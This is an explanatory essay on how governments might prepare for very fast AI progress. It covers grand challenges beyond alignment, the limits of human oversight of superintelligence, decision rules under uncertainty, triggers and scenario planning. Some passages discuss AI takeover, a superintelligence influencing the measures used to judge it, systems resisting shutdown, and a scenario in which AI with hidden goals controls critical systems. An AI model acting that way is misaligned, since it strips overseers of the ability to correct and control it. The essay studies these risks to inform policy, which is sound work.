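To show what much faster technological progress would mean for governments, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the century after 1925 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. People and institutions would not speed up along with technology, so the effect on them would be as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

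### The problems beyond loss of control

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the future depends on more than whether AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend it to have. They describe a range of "grand challenges", developments that could each change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, depending on how people handle them. AI takeover is one, but most of the others could arise even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Many people who expect superintelligence think instead that alignment decides everything, because humanity loses control if it fails and AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

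Obedient AI could make concentration of power worse. Dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert them. A ruler with an automated army and bureaucracy would not need their loyalty. A regime could also make itself permanent by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI system and using it to staff its offices for centuries. Treaties enforced by machines could bind countries long after both sides came to regret them.

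New weapons might spread too quickly for defences to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Engineered diseases could be deadlier than natural ones, and automated factories could build far larger nuclear arsenals.

Policy on digital minds is difficult because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Companies will have commercial reasons to build systems that act as if they have feelings, and to train systems to deny having any. Society could grant rights to machines that feel nothing, or mistreat vast numbers of beings that suffer.

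A country with a temporary lead could claim resources in space far greater than those on Earth, and so come to dominate other countries without attacking anyone. The rest of the list covers competition that rewards recklessness, damage to public reasoning, the risk of wasting AI's benefits, and unforeseen developments.

### Which problems can wait for aligned superintelligence?

It makes sense to leave some problems to later AI. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, a larger search by human chemists now would achieve little. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a test for telling such problems from those that people should work on now.

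Policymakers cannot postpone a problem that will arrive before AI can help with it. For example, a group might use AI of only moderate ability to seize a country. Superintelligence could not restore the balance of power afterwards, because the group would control it.

A problem also can't wait if the chance to solve it will soon pass. Governments are already setting precedents on autonomous weapons, and in early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. The last space agreement of comparable importance was then nearly sixty years old. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of controlling everything, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

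Early work is also worthwhile if it brings superintelligent help sooner, improves that help or gives more people access to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that in 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI systems, and that governments would need time to change their rules and train staff. Sometimes the best plan is to postpone the problem. A temporary ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System would give people time to get superintelligent advice on how to divide what lies there.

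Greg Colbourn objected in the online discussion of the paper (2025) that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned. Colbourn put the chance of AI takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and called for a worldwide ban. On this view, the other problems will never arise. Moorhouse replied that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin the other preparations, yet couples do not spend almost their entire budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that, unlike a car crash, takeover is likely if superintelligence is built.

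Moorhouse compared someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely with someone who thinks it is 1% likely. If work on every problem is equally effective, the more worried person should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the less worried one does. But they should still value work on other problems 0.4 times as highly, because they think people have a 40% chance of keeping control, compared with 99%. At Colbourn's estimate of 90%, this falls to 0.1 times. Colbourn added that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, preparing for a world with it is redundant, and Moorhouse accepted the logic.

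The arithmetic supports a mixed plan for anyone who thinks alignment has a fair chance, and an almost complete focus on prevention for someone as pessimistic as Colbourn. The other problems could still return, because Colbourn would allow superintelligence once developers could build it safely.

### What rises and falls compared with ordinary technology policy

Superintelligence would make control of the technology a central question for policy, because whoever controls it might be able to take over the state. Governments worry about safety and price when they regulate cars or medicines, but not about a manufacturer seizing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democracies to spread data centres and chip production among themselves, and want many parties to have access to leading AI systems. The quality of the people in office would also matter more, because they may make decisions that their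 successors cannot reverse. Questions that few ministries now consider urgent, such as the legal status of digital minds and the ownership of asteroids, would become more urgent.

Research that AI will soon do better than people becomes a lower priority. So does trial and error, which works only if mistakes can be corrected in time. Guaranteeing that a redistributive programme exists matters more than its exact size. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also think that AI researchers may have to give up some of science's usual openness and consider how others could use their findings.

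It is harder to say whether policy should aim for faster AI progress, which would bring benefits sooner but give institutions less time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier might help, because AI software would then have less room to improve before it ran short of computing power, and the fastest phase would be gentler. Colbourn called this reckless, since nobody knows what level of ability would set off the explosion. The objection is strong because the proposal relies on judging that threshold correctly, and a mistake could be irreversible.

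### How much depends on very fast progress?

If a century of progress took fifty years, governments would have time for elections, treaties and pilot schemes, and could handle more of these problems as they arose. The case for emergency powers and very fast decisions would weaken, and the vast surplus would come later.

Other conclusions depend on what AI can do, however quickly it develops. An automated army would free a ruler from needing human supporters, whether it took two years to build or twenty. An AI system that could persuade anyone of anything would undermine consent even if it arrived gradually. Even if progress were slow, everyone would share the risk of extinction, and digital voters could copy themselves.

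MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation for an intelligence explosion would be only a small burden if the explosion never came, and compare it to home insurance. That is true of training officials, or of adding a clause to a space treaty that takes effect only if an intelligence explosion begins, but much less so of moving data centres or delaying the most advanced AI. A government that doubts the forecast of very fast progress therefore has little reason to put off the first kind of measure, but good reason to examine the second kind closely.

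### Is the list too long to act on?

Many problems meet a threshold of one thousandth of the future's value, and the deferral test removes few of them. The clearest cases that MacAskill and Moorhouse would defer are nanotechnology and technologies for reshaping people's preferences, but they still want a few people to develop expertise in these areas. They do not rank the remaining problems or estimate what it would cost to address them, so a finance ministry could not write a budget from the list.

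They reply that many of the most promising measures help with several problems at once, including some that nobody has foreseen. Examples are AI tools that check claims, higher pay for technical experts in government, and more competent leaders. Focusing on one problem could also make another worse. Merging all advanced AI development into one project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give a few people great power. Giving digital minds rights might leave them with less reason to rebel, but it might also rule out some ways of controlling them.

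The test is more useful when planners apply it to particular measures instead of whole problems. In space policy, governments can put off deciding how to divide distant galaxies, but not the wording of a treaty already under negotiation. For digital minds, researchers could start now on working out which rights would make sense, while legislators could leave a full legal code until they know more about those minds. Sorting measures this way gives a government a manageable list of early tasks, though it must still decide which to fund first.

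### Can people oversee what they cannot assess?

Most of these aims assume that people will be able to judge whether AI is doing what they want. Institutions already let people supervise experts who know more than they do. Few legislators could run a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and appoint a replacement. These checks are partly independent, so bank leaders who explain their decisions badly must still answer questions and may lose their jobs.

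In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argues that this independence would disappear with superintelligence. Each check relies on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. If they lose that ability, they can no longer evaluate explanations, tell whether a sanction is deserved or contest a decision effectively, so the checks fail together.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Opaque reasoning is hidden, but people could follow it if they had access or better tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was opaque because its developer claimed trade secrets, though the statistics were simple. The court allowed judges to consult it, with warnings, but not to let it determine sentences. Incomprehensible reasoning would exceed human understanding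 even if every step were visible. A judge could not then form an independent view to compare with the machine's advice, and that advice might in practice become the decision.

People might instead trust a system because of its results, as patients trust doctors whose reasoning they cannot follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that AI could earn such trust by making accurate forecasts or solving mathematical problems whose answers people can check. In parts of mathematics, computers can already verify proofs that few people could follow, but no such procedure can verify a tax system or a foreign policy. Rost adds that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and might influence the measures people use to judge it.

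Rost's verdict applies to a single superintelligence that has binding authority over a limited field and at least tries to carry out its mandate. It fails four of six requirements for good governance for structural reasons. Better design might fix two of those failures, the risk that its mandate will grow and the danger of relying on one system. Several AI systems that checked one another might help with the danger of relying on one. Fixing the other two, its inability to justify decisions in terms citizens can follow and its uncontrolled power over them, would require new political theory.

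One objection is that Rost takes these standards from democratic theory, so an agent defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This shows that the standards can distinguish between human institutions, but the agent's failure to give understandable reasons still follows almost directly from how it is defined. The point about checks failing together is more informative, because it gives governments a reason not to count several safeguards as independent when they all depend on the same ability.

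Milder forms of the problem already exist. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) treats superintelligence as less pressing than the habit of delegating judgement to systems that institutions cannot fully examine. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), meaningful oversight requires people to watch AI agents in real time and override them when necessary. That will often be unrealistic when agents work alone in unfamiliar situations, and may be impossible when their actions are irreversible. Constant supervision would also remove much of the reason for using the agents.

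Some kinds of oversight should keep working longer than others as AI systems become more capable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a companion to Rost's paper, assumes that a growing gap in ability between overseers and AI systems weakens oversight most where overseers must follow a system's reasoning, and less where they can intervene from outside. Governments could therefore limit what AI systems may do, favor tasks whose results people can observe, and keep the power to shut systems down. Shutdown works only if the system cannot or will not resist, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that for superintelligence.

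These limits would come under pressure if AI governed one field well, because legislatures might then hand it another. Each vote could be democratic and sensible, yet together the votes could leave people with little authority. An emergency would make handing over power more tempting, because human committees are slow. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's demand for fast decisions could push governments the same way, but they also allow for a government that can slow AI down, which could keep people in charge without having to match a machine's pace.

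## How can governments choose when the odds are disputed?

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on a model for estimating them. Superintelligence fits this definition because well-informed forecasters differ by decades on when it might arrive, and nobody has a tested model of what it would do. Decision theorists have developed several rules for choosing under such conditions, but the rules sometimes lead to different policies from the same facts.

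### One choice under four rules

Suppose a government can wait, build capacity, or put strict limits on AI development now. Building capacity means hiring experts, setting up tests and drafting legal powers without yet restricting anyone. Superintelligence then arrives either early or late. The table shows how much society loses in each case, using invented numbers and arbitrary units.

| Policy | Loss if superintelligence comes early | Loss if it comes late |
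|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 30 | 5 |
| Strict limits | 20 | 40 |

The expected value rule uses probabilities. The government multiplies each loss by its probability, adds the results for each policy and chooses the policy with the lowest total. If the chance of early arrival is *p*, the expected losses are:

- wait: 100*p*
- build capacity: 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 25*p*
- strict limits: 20*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 − 20*p*

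Waiting has the lowest expected loss only if *p* is below about 7%, and strict limits have the lowest only if it is above about 78%. Between those values, the government should build capacity. An official who puts *p* at 25% and another who puts it at 60% would choose the same policy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about the odds.

Maximin needs no probabilities. The government chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 30 for capacity and 40 for limits, so it builds capacity. But maximin ignores everything except the worst outcomes, so a government that followed it would accept a certain loss of 40 to avoid a remote chance of losing 41, even if the alternative would otherwise lead to no loss. Maximin also cannot rank the policies if every one leaves some possibility of human extinction, because their worst outcomes are then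 the same.

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the future that occurs. If superintelligence comes early, limits are best, and the regret is 80 for waiting, 10 for capacity and 0 for limits. If it comes late, waiting is best, and the regrets are 0, 5 and 40. The maximums are 80, 10 and 40, so the government again builds capacity.

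Robust decision making, a procedure that researchers at RAND developed, looks for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures even if it is not the best in any of them. Planners then search for the conditions in which the policy would fail, and improve it. If this government considers any loss above 35 unacceptable, only capacity is acceptable in both futures, although it is the best policy in neither. If the limit were 25, no policy would be acceptable in both, and the planners would have to design a new one.

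### When capacity comes too late

In this example, capacity does well because it works even if superintelligence comes early. But if capacity takes three years to build and superintelligence arrives in two, the government would have half-trained staff, unfinished tests and draft laws. We can represent this by raising capacity's loss in the early case from 30 to 80 and keeping every other number the same.

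| Rule | Capacity is ready in time | Capacity is not ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wait if *p* is below 7%, limits if above 78%, otherwise capacity | Wait if *p* is below 20%, limits if above 37%, otherwise capacity |
| Maximin | Capacity | Limits |
| Minimax regret | Capacity | Limits |
| Robust policy (no loss above 35) | Capacity | None |

The expected loss from building capacity is now 5 + 75*p*, and capacity is the best choice only if the chance of early arrival is between 20% and about 37%. Capacity's maximum regret rises to 60, compared with 40 for limits. The official who puts the chance at 25% still prefers capacity, but the one who puts it at 60% now prefers limits.

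The two versions have the same odds of early arrival and differ only in lead time. That difference changes the answer under every rule except expected value, where it moves the thresholds a long way. A government therefore needs to know how long its own measures will take, which is easier to find out than when superintelligence will arrive. It can check how long it took to hire its last hundred specialists or pass its last technology law.

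Governments may not know whether capacity would be ready before an early arrival. If early and late arrival are equally likely, limits have the lower expected loss once the chance that capacity would come too late for an early arrival exceeds one half. But limits also take time, because a legislature must pass them and inspectors must be able to enforce them. If that also took three years, the loss under limits in the early case would rise, and the argument for choosing them would weaken or disappear.

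The second version also exposes a flaw in minimax regret. Suppose there is a fourth invented option, subsidising AI developers, which loses 100 if superintelligence comes early and gains 30 if it comes late. Adding this option increases the regret from every other policy in the late case. The maximum regret from limits rises to 70, while that from capacity stays at 60, so a government following the rule switches from limits to capacity. It does so even though it rejects the subsidy and the outcomes of limits and capacity are unchanged. A lobbyist could therefore change the decision by getting an unattractive option onto the list.

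### Robust decision making in practice

Planners usually predict the future first and then look for the best policy for that future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that this can end in deadlock when people dispute the prediction, or in overconfidence when they trust it. RAND's analysts start instead with a proposed plan and run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They then use a statistical search to find what the cases where the plan fails have in common, and planners use the result to amend the plan.

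In 2005, a water agency in Southern California drew up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's own performance. In 120 of them, the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. Nearly all of these overruns came from three conditions occurring together: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected.

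The agency could then work out what it had to do at once and what could wait. The number of high-cost cases fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted when the gap passed a set size. It fell to 25 if the agency also did more early work on recycling and on storing water for dry years. The agency's customers could agree on this plan even though some of them doubted climate change.

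Terrorism insurance was a more contentious case. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money under almost any assumption except that Congress would pay nothing, and Congress renewed it.

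This result depended very little on anyone's estimate of the odds. The analysts showed which beliefs would justify rejecting the guarantee, and legislators could see that they did not hold those beliefs. A government could use the same approach for AI by asking what someone would have to believe for waiting to be the best policy. In the first version of the invented table, they would have to believe that the chance of early arrival is below 7%.

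In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad question whether the method really avoids probabilities. If planners favour the policy that does acceptably in the largest share of futures, they seem to treat every future as equally likely. The figure of 120 failures in 200 depends on how many dry futures the analysts put into the sample. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders of the method may be able to answer this objection. The insurance study largely avoids the problem because its main result was a boundary between two sets of assumptions, which the analysts could draw without counting cases.

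They also defend choosing a "good enough" policy over the one that is best in the most futures, by comparing futures to voters. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In the first version of the table, limits are best in one future and waiting is best in the other, so counting only first choices would eliminate capacity. But if a policy gets one approval for each future in which its loss is 35 or less, capacity gets two approvals and each of the others gets one.

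Nobody can yet check whether robust decision making leads to better results over many decades, since RAND developed it only around 2000. A more immediate problem for superintelligence planning is that, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has a validated model of how AI's abilities turn into changes in society, whereas the water agency had a reasonable model of rain, aquifers and pipes. Planners can still vary their assumptions and look for what makes a plan fail, but they should not put much weight on the proportion of simulated futures in which it succeeds. Analysts may also have left out the future that actually occurs.

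### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

The water agency gained a great deal by putting off part of its decision. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and there are two ways to measure it.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a measure of robustness that Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed in 1972. It scores a government's first step by the share of currently reachable, acceptable long-run outcomes that would remain reachable afterward. If there are ten such outcomes and hiring inspectors would leave nine within reach, that step scores 0.9. If merging all AI development into one state project would leave three, it scores 0.3. The measure is simple, but it gives every acceptable outcome equal weight, however likely or desirable it is, so it still relies on hidden probabilities.

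The other measure uses expected value. If early and late arrival are equally likely in the first version of the table, the best policy is capacity, with an expected loss of 17.5. If the government could learn which future was coming before it chose, it would impose limits in the early case and lose 20, or wait in the late case and lose nothing. Its expected loss would be 10, so the information is worth 7.5 units.

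This holds only if limits still work when the information arrives. If the delay raised the loss under limits in the early case from 20 to 35, the expected loss would be 17.5 again, and waiting would gain nothing. With a longer delay, the government would do better to build capacity at once. Waiting has option value only while the options remain available, which again depends on lead times. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* builds a policy programme around keeping options available.

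In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive to last until it is nearly here, when only crude emergency responses will be possible. Officials who hear that experts disagree may feel free to believe whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year.

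### Which mistake would cost more?

Many people who want early action argue that being unprepared for superintelligence would be a much worse mistake than preparing too soon. A government that prepares early has spent some money too soon if superintelligence comes late, but being unprepared when it comes early could result in a catastrophe. They conclude that a government should plan for early arrival even if it thinks late arrival is more likely.

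In their study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that governments that fail to prepare risk dangerous AI capabilities being deployed without safeguards, safety failures, chaotic regulation and the loss of competitive position to better-organised countries. If AI that transforms society comes only in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

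They reply that preparing too much also does harm, which people tend to overlook because it is spread out and slow to appear, while a disaster is vivid and has obvious culprits. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present problems. Compliance costs hurt small firms more than large ones. Barriers to publishing AI models openly could concentrate power in a few companies, and restrictions could make it harder to use AI to defend against hackers. Some researchers may drop promising ideas, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Taken to its extreme, the asymmetry argument would also justify almost any spending, because someone can always point to a catastrophe that a little more might prevent.

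The invented table partly supports both sides. Building capacity adds 5 units of loss if superintelligence comes late, and prevents 70 if it comes early and the capacity is ready in time, so the asymmetry argument is strong for measures like this. Strict limits add 40 in the late case, so the argument is much weaker for them, and anyone who uses it should say how likely early arrival is. Even a large asymmetry does not settle the choice by itself. At a 5% chance of early arrival, waiting has the lowest expected loss, although its worst outcome is by far the worst in the table. The table also leaves open how much a government should give up to reduce a small risk of extinction, because that loss may be too large to express in ordinary units.

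### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues recommend sorting policies by how much they depend on timelines. Some are worthwhile whether AI transforms society in 2030, in 2050 or through a technique not yet invented. These include bringing technical experts into government, building the capacity to test AI systems, developing ways to track progress and creating forums where countries can coordinate. Because these policies strengthen institutions and aren't tied to a particular technology, they should keep their value if the technology changes. Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that transformative AI will arrive early, while a wait-and-see policy on jobs assumes that it will arrive late. Governments that adopt such policies should state the assumption openly and arrange to review it.

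This advice is sensible, but it resembles the choice of capacity in the first version of the table and has the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they describe "may not mature in time". They conclude that governments should begin at once and put the quickest measures first. But a measure that fails in the early case is not robust. A planner who takes this concession seriously also has to consider limits or delay, which depend more on the date but might give the other measures time to mature.

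The study puts support for AI research, computing facilities and training in a separate category, to be continued steadily whatever the forecasts, because research programmes and skilled workforces take years to build and stopping and restarting them is expensive. This reasoning is sound for a government whose main aim is to stay competitive, and the study treats American leadership in AI as a benefit. But these investments may also bring superintelligence sooner, and a government worried about early arrival has to take that into account.

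### What evidence should start a response?

A trigger is an observable event that planners have agreed will start a review or a response. Sarma and colleagues argue that different policies need different kinds of evidence.

For security and safety, governments should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do. A model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it. Officials therefore need access to advanced systems before release, and staff who can test them. The evidence should also cover practical obstacles, since good instructions may be of little use to someone without a laboratory. On this subject Sarma and colleagues accept the asymmetry argument and want governments to plan for the earliest plausible dates, because building testing facilities too soon would do much less harm than being unprepared for a dangerous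 ability.

If disruption takes years, governments can adjust policies on jobs and training in response to changes that economists can measure, such as lost jobs, falling wages or rising productivity. But if AI quickly automates a wide range of office work, people may have no comparable jobs to retrain for. Governments also need years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and set up retraining programmes, so they have to start long before they have the evidence to decide whether to pay out the money.

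The same division helps with other slow measures. A government can do the slow part, such as drafting and hiring, before any trigger and leave only the quick part for afterward. Otherwise it has to set the trigger so low that false alarms are common.

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider a late timeline: AI completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The second may happen soon, given how quickly AI's share of Anthropic's research work rose during 2026, although it is debatable whether that work counts as "substantially automated". At a similar pace, the time between such an event and the danger could be much shorter than three years.

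### Should triggers work automatically?

A trip wire is a trigger that sets off a response without a further decision. Sarma and colleagues advise against using one for national strategy. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that were meant to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Planners find it hard to specify the right threshold in advance, experts dispute its meaning when AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

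Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, takes the opposite view and argues that public bodies should write "if-then" rules in advance when uncertainty is high. These rules should automatically trigger tighter access, independent review, closer human oversight or suspension if AI gains certain abilities or incidents follow certain patterns. Xavier also wants a fixed review every three or six months. The proposal is a framework built from earlier reports, and nobody has tested it.

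Governments ignored earlier milestones, and both sides can use this to support their case. Sarma and colleagues take it as evidence that thresholds are poor guides to action. A supporter of automatic rules could reply that governments did nothing because they had never committed to act. Neither reading is conclusive, because an AI system that passes a law examination is not dangerous, and officials were probably right not to treat it as an emergency. A threshold tied to a serious danger would be a better test.

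The two proposals also concern different decisions. Xavier writes mainly about ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI. If a tax office suspends a faulty program by mistake, it can switch it back on the next week. Sarma and colleagues consider national strategy, where an automatic response could damage an industry or alarm a rival state. This suggests making a response automatic if a mistake would be easy to reverse. For more drastic measures, the review could be automatic, with a deadline for a decision, so that officials cannot ignore the event but can still judge what it means.

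### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Governments do not have to put everything into one policy. They can assign some people to prepare for early arrival and others to prepare for late arrival, but they need some way to divide the effort. The obvious method is to follow the odds, so that a scenario with a 20% chance gets 20% of the staff. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, shows why this is wrong. The value of one more unit of work on a scenario is the probability of that scenario times what the extra unit would achieve in it:

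value of extra work = *p* × *m*

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem and *m* is the chance that one more unit of work solves it. Cotton-Barratt assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. One more unit of work therefore adds less when many people are already working on the problem, or will be before the deadline. If ten teams will work on one problem and a hundred on another, an extra team raises the chance of success about ten times as much on the first.

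If superintelligence comes early, there will have been less time to work on it. Work aimed at early arrival can therefore be more valuable even if early arrival is unlikely. To see how large the effect might be, Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. "Early" meant within 20 years of 2015 and "late" meant in the following 50. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that people understood what would help in the early case 1.5 times as well, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives:

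0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

On this model, extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable. But the model assumes that work done now does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that a field grows exponentially, so someone who makes it 1% larger today also makes it 1% larger at any later date. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The researchers' median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so on the second model extra work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

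Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them. Their results suggest that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, and weakly support more work on early arrival. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people, who disagreed enough to reverse the result, and those guesses are now old. If arrival in either period were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, work on early arrival would come out ahead by a factor of 15 in one model and 3 in the other. But far more people now work on AI safety, and many of them expect superintelligence soon.

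### Should most effort go to short timelines?

Two further points support concentrating on short timelines. AI is probably more likely to take control if progress is very fast, and people who prepare for superintelligence to arrive early may still be useful if it arrives late. A research team formed to deal with an emergency in 2027 can work on something else in 2030, but forming the team after the emergency would be too late.

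Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that effort does not obviously do more good in futures where advanced AI arrives soon. It compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. With more time, people can train researchers, found organisations and understand the problem better. Some projects, such as building a community of AI safety researchers in China, cannot succeed within a year. People who postpone all such work until they know they have time may start too late.

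The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a very fast transition is more likely to leave power in a few hands. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction. Funders probably cannot, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Efforts to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, do the most good if there are more than ten years left.

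Forethought calls this a rough note, and some of its inputs are contestable. One is the assumption that later arrival would give authoritarian governments, particularly China's, more influence and so make the future worse. Not all governments will accept this, but the distinction between people and money does not depend on it and also applies to governments. Officials who already have expertise and authority can do the most about early arrival, while large new budgets will have more effect in the medium term.

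Long projects can be worthwhile even if AI might overtake them. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord put the chance that AI would transform the world within five years at about one in five. A project that needs five years to produce results, such as writing a book, would then keep 80% of its expected value. On the shorter timelines that some forecasters adopted in November, it would keep less than half. In an interview summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allows for a loss of that size but says some long projects could achieve ten or a hundred times as much as the alternatives. A project with ten times the value of the alternatives would still have five times their value after losing half. Founding an institution or negotiating a treaty might achieve that much, but a planner should have evidence of this before relying on it.

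Ord also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish later. Someone who spends four years on a treaty that superintelligence makes irrelevant will regret it, but the decision may have been right given what they knew. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that the same feeling would instead discourage people from preparing for superintelligence to arrive early, because they would look silly if it didn't. Under the minimax regret rule, regret is a measured loss, not an emotion. But the rule ignores probability, so a government that follows it may give too much weight to an unlikely future.

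Ord proposes that people specialise. A government should make sure that someone is preparing for each period in which superintelligence could plausibly arrive, but not every office needs to prepare for all of them. A team that tests new AI models can plan for next year while diplomats work on a treaty that may take ten.

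## How are plans tested before the event?

Governments cannot try out a policy for superintelligence and start again if it fails, so planners test policies against imagined futures. They write scenarios, which are accounts of how events might unfold. They also run tabletop exercises, in which people play officials or company heads and decide together how to respond to an invented crisis.

Military planners were using war games to study nuclear catastrophe by the 1960s, when Herman Kahn of RAND pioneered the use of scenarios. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits scenario planning with helping Shell outperform its rivals after the 1973 oil shock, a case that made the method popular in business. But this is only one success, and companies whose scenarios missed the shock had little reason to publicise them.

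### An official set of scenarios

In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for government departments to plan against. The office had built an earlier set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five factors that were important and very uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office treated job losses as a sixth factor and rewrote all the scenarios.

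| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few people lose their jobs, and defences contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best ones, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and allies agree on safety standards |
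| Transformation Economy | The same | Many office workers lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The US and China race, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The scenarios leave out any response by the British government, so that a department can insert its own policy and ask how it would fare. For example, a scheme that retrains junior office workers for other office jobs might be enough in Slow Burn, where AI replaces mainly junior staff. But in Transformation Economy, AI could also do most of the jobs they were retraining for. The department would learn that it needs something else for that future, such as income support, without having to decide how likely that future is.

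The office deliberately gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and warns that they generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although law, cost or public distrust might prevent this. The range of scenarios may also be too narrow. In Take-Off, AI starts to outperform experts in 2029, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters now think this could well happen before 2028. A plan that does well in all five scenarios could therefore still fail if superintelligence comes early.

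### Scenario scrutiny

The British scenarios help planners explore many futures. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to test a single plan. Its supporters try to write a detailed, plausible story in which the plan makes the world better, and look for the point where the story breaks down. In outline, they do the following:

1. Say who would do what. A call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may turn out to have no content beyond approval of democracy.
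2. Write down the events in order, asking at each point what happens next. "Beat China to AGI" does not specify what the winner should do with a lead of perhaps a year.
3. Check everyone's incentives. If a government in the story keeps an agreement that it would gain by breaking, the writers have to explain why.
4. Change an assumption. Aligning AI might be harder than expected, or the head of the leading company might secretly want to be a dictator.
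5. Repair the policy and go through the story again.

The project's writers tried this with a pause in AI development. They wanted the United States and China to agree to stop before either had AI that could outdo the best human programmers. But both countries would have been racing until then and would have reason to continue in secret, and much of the technology needed to verify that the other had stopped did not exist. The writers went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop it. They also made it a higher priority in their advice for the present.

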